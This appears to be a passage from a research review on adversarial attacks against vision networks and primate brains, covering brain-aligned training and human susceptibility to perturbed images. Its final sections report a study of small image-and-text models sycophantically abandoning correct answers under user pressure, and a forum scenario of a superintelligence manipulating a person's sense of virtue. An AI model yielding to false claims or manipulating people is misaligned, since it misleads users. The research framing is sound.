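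They also suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept. Later areas might be insensitive to the kinds of shift that the perturbations cause, which could resolve the paradox without any error correction. Some combinations of sites were much harder to activate than others. If the hard ones include the combinations that distinguish object categories, perception could be stable even though activity in most of IT is easy to shift. The experiments did not test this. The equivalent question in people is also open. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) applies small perturbations to models fitted to human brain scans, but treats their effect on real brain responses as unknown.

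### Fooling people

Guo and colleagues' other explanation, that recognition itself is not robust, has to be tested by measuring behaviour. In a 2023 study, Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab. The researchers computed the perturbations using an ordinary ResNet50 and three robustified versions.

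At an l2 budget of 30, perturbations from the network made robust with a budget of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations from the ordinary network had little effect on people's answers and could not steer them towards a chosen category. The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the intended category 55% of the time.

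Nobody can run a white-box attack on a person, so to compare people with networks fairly, the team needed a network that the attacker didn't have full access to. They used a second robustified network of the same design, trained from a different random start. It took about twice the perturbation budget to make people err at the same rate as this network. Even this gap may overstate human robustness, because perturbations probably transfer more easily between two networks with the same architecture and training than from a network to a brain.

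### Does a budget of 30 change what the image shows?

With a budget of 30, an attacker may be able to put a different object in the picture, and a person who then reports the new object isn't making a mistake. Guo and colleagues, including DiCarlo and Lee, had raised this problem with earlier studies, such as that of Yuan and colleagues. They cited work by Tramèr and colleagues showing that above an l2 budget of about 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting in the target object, without using a model of vision. DiCarlo and Lee then used a budget of 30 for the main results of the 2023 study.

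As a control, that study blended each photograph with one from the target category, within the same budget. Blending did not make people choose that category at any budget up to 30. The best robustified network found far more efficient changes, which needed a budget of about 9 to make people choose the target more than 10% of the time, compared with about 47 for blending.

But blending is a poor substitute for pasting, because it spreads the change over the whole picture. Two photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 moves one photograph only 23% of the way towards another. If the change were confined to one area, the same budget could completely replace about 5% of the picture, since (30/130)² is roughly 0.05. In an image 224 pixels wide, that is a square about 52 pixels wide, large enough for a recognisable animal. Gaziv and colleagues did not report a pasting control.

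Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect persists when people look slightly longer. This makes it more likely that the images change what people see, but it also makes them less like the usual adversarial image, which a person recognises correctly after a proper look. The results at a budget of 30 are good evidence that robustified networks have learned which features matter to people, but weaker evidence that people share the networks' vulnerability. The effect at a budget of about 9 is more relevant to whether people share it, because that budget is well below the level at which pasting works, but people chose the target only about one time in ten.

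Even a standard perturbation budget can change some images so much that they no longer fit their original labels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked CIFAR-10 images with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and asked people to classify the ones that fooled their best network. They estimate that people would get about 90% of all the attacked images right, because the rest no longer fit their labels. The network scored 74%, though the attack was designed to fool the network and not people.

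Much smaller perturbations can influence people too, if the test is sensitive enough. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. Pixel values changed by at most 2 to 16 steps out of 255. People chose the version perturbed towards the target category more often than chance, by about 3 to 7 percentage points on average, depending on the experiment. Neither choice contradicted what the photograph showed, so people can be influenced by these perturbations and still recognise the object.

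## Does making a network more brain-like make it more robust?

Three separate claims often go under the name of brain-inspired robustness:

- Among existing networks, those that resemble the brain more closely tend to withstand attacks better.
- Changing a network to make it more brain-like makes it more robust.
- Copying the brain would protect networks better than adversarial training does.

A correlation between how brain-like a network is and how robust it is doesn't establish that one causes the other. Even if making a fragile network more brain-like improves its robustness, it may still be far less robust than an adversarially trained one.

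### Do brain-like networks tend to be robust?

The 2020 comparison of 30 networks found a strong correlation, but it measured brain-likeness with a single set of V1 recordings. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared 118 networks on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests for vision models. Some benchmarks score a network against recordings from V1, IT and the areas between them, V2 and V4. Others compare its answers with people's, or measure its accuracy on difficult images such as low-contrast ones. The researchers then ran AutoAttack on every network at l-infinity budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, which are small enough that the networks still differ in robustness.

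Average scores predicted robustness poorly. The average neural score explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack, compared with about 72% for the 2020 study's correlation of 0.85. The average behavioural score explained 7.1% at the smallest attack budget and had no significant relationship with robustness at the two larger ones.

Some benchmarks correlated much more strongly with robustness. Two of the strongest measure how well a network predicts neural responses to naturalistic textures in V1 and V2, and the V1 benchmark uses the same recordings as the 2020 study. The larger comparison is therefore consistent with the earlier one, but it shows that the correlation depends on which benchmark is used to measure similarity to the brain. Robust networks also did well on tests that give an object the surface texture of a different object and check whether the network identifies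 the object by its shape. Hoak and colleagues describe all of these as measures of selectivity for texture, but predicting how V1 neurons respond to a texture is a different ability from ignoring texture when naming an object.

Scores on benchmarks of human-like behaviour often correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets, possibly because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which could also make a network's answers less like people's.

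Hoak and colleagues left all seven VOneNets out of the comparison because AutoAttack would not run on them. They suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated these networks' robustness. The failure to run is weak evidence for that, since Su and Kempe ran AutoAttack on networks with a simulated V1. The VOneNet's collapse under PGD at standard budgets is much stronger evidence that its robustness is limited.

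### A test based on decisions

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, asked whether networks and monkeys sort images in the same way. They used existing recordings from two macaques, with 100 neurons per animal in V4 and IT, and 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. For each pair of systems (a network and a monkey, for example), the method works as follows:

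1. Take two categories, such as cars and planes, and reduce each system's responses to 25 dimensions.
2. Find the axis that best separates the two categories in each system.
3. Record where each image falls on that axis. This is its decision variable: a clear car lies far towards one end, and an ambiguous one lies near the middle.
4. Correlate the positions in one system with those in the other, separately within each category, and average over all the pairs of categories.

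Working within categories matters, because otherwise any two systems that can tell cars from planes would score highly. The researchers also correct for noise, which lowers a correlation even between identical systems:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

Here r_AB is the typical correlation between half of system A's neurons or units and half of system B's, and r_AA and r_BB are the correlations between two halves of the same system. If the two halves of each system correlate at 0.5, a raw correlation of 0.25 between the systems becomes 0.5 after correction.

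| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robustified networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Robustified networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks more similar to one another but no more similar to the monkeys. Among the 43 ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy matched the monkeys less well (r = −0.70). Two animals and 200 neurons are a small basis for a general conclusion, but the gap between 0.57 and 0.27 is large.

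### Why measures of brain-likeness disagree

In the 2020 study, robustified networks predicted V1 better than any ordinary network did, but they look no more brain-like here. This is partly because the two studies used different brain areas and images. They also used different measures. The regression behind neural predictivity can reweight any of a network's units, so it can draw on information that the network hardly uses to classify objects. The decision-variable method uses only the axis that separates two categories. A network could therefore contain everything needed to predict IT neurons but still differ from a monkey's brain in which cars it represents as most car-like.

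Differences in accuracy can distort a comparison too. Many studies measure shared errors with Cohen's kappa, which counts how often two observers agree beyond what chance would produce. If their accuracies differ by d, kappa has a ceiling:

$$\kappa \le \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}$$

When two systems' accuracies differ by 30 percentage points, kappa can't exceed about 0.45, however similar their judgements are. Earlier studies using kappa had found that networks trained on larger datasets agree better with people, which seems to contradict the table. Qian and colleagues think this limit explains part of the conflict. Those networks are more accurate on distorted images, so their accuracy is closer to people's and their maximum possible kappa is higher. When they fitted the same kind of classifier to every system and computed kappa on the monkey data, the results broadly agreed with those from their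 own method.

### Training a network to match IT

Testing the second claim requires changing a network. The VOneNets changed the front of the network, whereas Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) targeted a late layer in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*. They trained a network to classify objects and, at the same time, to make that layer behave like monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

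According to Mineault and colleagues, the neural data came from 188 IT neurons and 2,880 greyscale images, and the network was CORnet-S. The training penalised differences in centred kernel alignment, which compares patterns of similarity. If IT responds similarly to two images, the network's layer should too. The method therefore copies how a population of neurons arranges images, without requiring individual units to match individual neurons.

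MIT News' *When computer vision works more like a brain* compares a network trained with neural data to one of similar size trained without it. The network trained with neural data matched the inferior temporal (IT) cortex better, even on new images and in a monkey whose recordings weren't used in training. It also behaved more like people, tending to succeed and fail on the same images.

Its accuracy under attack also rose. Mineault and colleagues report gains of 20.9 percentage points at an l-infinity budget of 0.001 and 13.3 points at an l2 budget of 0.25 on the kind of images used in the recordings. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, the gains were 11.1 points at an l-infinity budget of 0.002 and 9.6 points at an l2 budget of 0.2. These are real improvements from a small amount of neural data, but the attacks were very weak, since an l-infinity budget of 0.001 is about one-sixteenth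 of the usual ImageNet budget.

DiCarlo acknowledged in MIT News that stronger attacks still fooled the network, but said that they fool people too. That is true, but his lab began to steer people's answers at an l2 budget of about 9, which is 36 times the larger l2 budget used on the network here. A true white-box attack on a person might need less, but his remark doesn't show that the network had come close to human robustness.

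The success of this training is consistent with the finding that IT neurons are easy to perturb, because units in an ordinary network were about ten times more sensitive than IT sites. A network can gain a lot of robustness by becoming more like IT, even if IT itself is no more robust than a robustified network.

It is less clear why the method works. The network learned from IT's responses to unaltered images, which contain no direct information about how IT responds to adversarial ones. Mineault and colleagues say the field has no theory for this, and mention a preference for coarse patterns as a possible factor. Related work with 8,000 neurons from mouse V1 improved accuracy on noisy greyscale CIFAR-10 images by 22.5 points. This suggests the benefit isn't specific to primates or to IT, although random noise is a much easier test than an attack.

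### Does robustness make a network brain-like?

Adversarial training could also make networks more like the brain. McNeal and Ratan Murty argue for a version of this in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (2025). They fitted 14 ordinary networks and several robustified ResNet-50s to brain scans of four people, using regions that respond most to faces, bodies or places. The networks predicted the scans about equally well. But image changes with an l2 size of 5, which a pilot experiment suggested people couldn't notice, shifted the ordinary networks' predictions far more than the robustified networks' predictions.

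The researchers then asked whether a perturbation made for one network also affected the others. Perturbations from ordinary networks barely transferred, so these networks were sensitive to different patterns. Perturbations from robustified networks transferred better, especially to other robustified networks. With larger budgets, the perturbations from robustified networks also changed images in ways that made sense. Those meant to raise the predicted response of the face region made pictures look more face-like, and those for the place region turned people into parts of the background.

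Good transfer between robustified networks doesn't show that they share the brain's sensitivities. Qian and colleagues found that such networks agree closely with one another but are far from matching the monkeys, so they may have converged on a solution of their own. The face-like changes are better evidence because they fit what neuroscientists know about the region, but the study did not test them on real brains. McNeal and Ratan Murty also treat large responses to imperceptible changes as a flaw in a brain model, although IT neurons in monkeys show such responses. Brain scans average over many thousands of neurons, so they might not show this sensitivity.

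Reznik and colleagues tested the idea with human judgements. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of their four adversarially trained classifiers disagreed. For each image, a search program adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one classifier confidently labelled the result as, say, a lion and another labelled it as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

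Each classifier matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images made to expose its weaknesses. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed on an image, the classifiers matched their choice about 50% of the time.

The average agreement with human choices across the four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two targeted classifiers always gave opposite answers and every human choice therefore matched exactly one of them. None of the four scored much higher than the others, whereas in a simulation, a classifier whose category probabilities matched people's would have scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

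Seventeen other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the images, give a fairer estimate of the general gap. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These images are still harder than ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose them to make robust classifiers disagree. But among the 17, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust classifiers agreed more often with people.

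The two studies are compatible because they examine different images. Adversarial training controls a network's outputs only within a small distance of its training photographs. McNeal and Ratan Murty examined images close to photographs, where robustified networks may well have learned some of the features that matter to brains. Reznik and colleagues examined images further away, where the training does not determine the boundary between categories such as lions and race cars.

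### Would copying the brain beat adversarial training?

Most studies that train networks on neural data compare the result with ordinary networks, which is too weak a test of whether being brain-like makes a network more robust. Mineault and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison in simulation, with an adversarially trained network as the "teacher" in place of the brain. Using only unaltered examples, a "student" network learned from the teacher's labels and also had to match the similarity patterns in the teacher's inner layers.

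With the smallest training set of MNIST-1D, a simple artificial dataset, a student trained on labels alone classified 45% of examples correctly under attack. Training the student to match the teacher's inner layers raised this to 62%, but adversarial training reached 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one more point. Even that is useful, because Mineault and colleagues estimate that a one-point gain would otherwise take about twice the computation. On CIFAR-10, the benefit of copying the teacher shrank and eventually disappeared as they added noise to its activity. This is a practical problem because real neural recordings are noisy. The researchers conclude that neural data offers a "rather narrow" direct path to robustness, though they hope that understanding the brain will inspire better methods.

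The simulation also favored copying because the teacher was known to be robust, which may not be true of the brain. Guo and colleagues found that units in robustified networks were slightly less sensitive than IT sites. The units in a perfect neuron-by-neuron copy of IT would therefore be no more robust than those in the robustified networks, which removes the simplest reason to expect that copying the brain would beat adversarial training.

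Which features of the brain are still worth copying depends on where the protection arises. If it arises in the IT population as a whole, designers should copy how responses vary across the population, which is closer to what the 2023 training did. If it arises in later brain areas, a network that copied IT but learned its final layer from labels would lack that protection, because its final layer could rely on the changes that those areas ignore.

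Networks could also copy human behaviour. Mineault and colleagues recommend large online experiments to map which perturbations people withstand, along with recordings of neurons' responses to adversarial images. These data would give a network direct information about robustness, unlike responses to ordinary photographs.

### Readings from AI safety

Mineault and colleagues place this work in a wider plan for AI safety. They argue that a system acting in the world needs reliable senses to be safe, and propose building "digital twins" of sensory areas, networks trained to predict how neurons respond to any input. Researchers would study what makes a twin robust and build the same mechanism into AI systems. They estimate from existing data that predicting 80% of the explainable variation in a neuron's responses to natural images would take about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1 and 26 hours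 in V4, which lies between V1 and IT.

Accuracy on natural images doesn't guarantee accuracy on adversarial ones, so they also call for recording neural responses to adversarial images. They note that attacks also fool language models and game-playing programs, but their evidence that neural data improves robustness comes from image classifiers. They don't want to copy people in every respect, because people are biased and wage war.

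The LessWrong forum discussion *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* goes much further, including an argument that the monkey results make value alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people value) "actually kinda easy". According to this argument, the human cortex has much the same structure throughout, so a person's concept of "good" is probably about as robust as their concept of "dog". If trained networks already match monkeys on "dog", a machine could learn a concept of "good" as robust as a person's.

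The thread also contains the opposite lesson, that robust value alignment is "so hard, it doesn't even work on humans". A superintelligent system that tried to excite the "virtue detector" in someone's brain might create surroundings that felt virtuous only to that person.

Both arguments draw conclusions about moral concepts from the responses of individual IT sites, and no experiment connects the two. Guo and colleagues did not test what the monkey perceived, let alone a general concept of a dog. Similar structure across the cortex also doesn't imply similar robustness, since the robustness of networks with the same architecture varies greatly with their training. The commenters, not DiCarlo, extended the findings to values.

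One suggestion in the thread is to make the optimiser satisfy the median of 100 people, or of many robustified networks, so that individual weaknesses cancel out. This works best when the weaknesses differ. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that robustified networks share many of theirs, so combining them would probably give less protection than combining networks with different weaknesses.

*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models with misleading words instead of altered pixels. It studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when a user disagrees, in 12 small open models that handle images and text. The researchers showed each model pictures with false claims about them, such as that a clearly visible dog wasn't there. If the model disagreed, a second message applied more pressure. The researchers also measured how well the image-processing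 part of each model predicted brain scans from eight people.

Models that better matched early visual cortex gave in to false descriptions of a picture less often (r = −0.441). The researchers suggest that an accurate record of what is in the picture helps a model resist a false description. But the evidence is weak. A permutation test, which checks how often shuffled data gives a correlation at least this strong, gave p = 0.071, and the correlation for visual cortex as a whole was not significant. Of 30 more detailed comparisons between brain regions and types of false claim, one reached p < 0.05, and it was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

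Some of the sycophancy scores are also puzzling. Three models agreed with exactly 80.7% of the claims on the first attempt, which may reflect how the prompts were worded or how the researchers' software read the answers.

Nobody has yet changed a model's match to early visual cortex to see whether its sycophancy changes, and comparisons between individual models suggest that other parts of the training matter more. Qwen2-VL-2B had the best match of the 12 models and gave in 73.1% of the time, while its close relative Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a slightly worse match and gave in 8.5% of the time.
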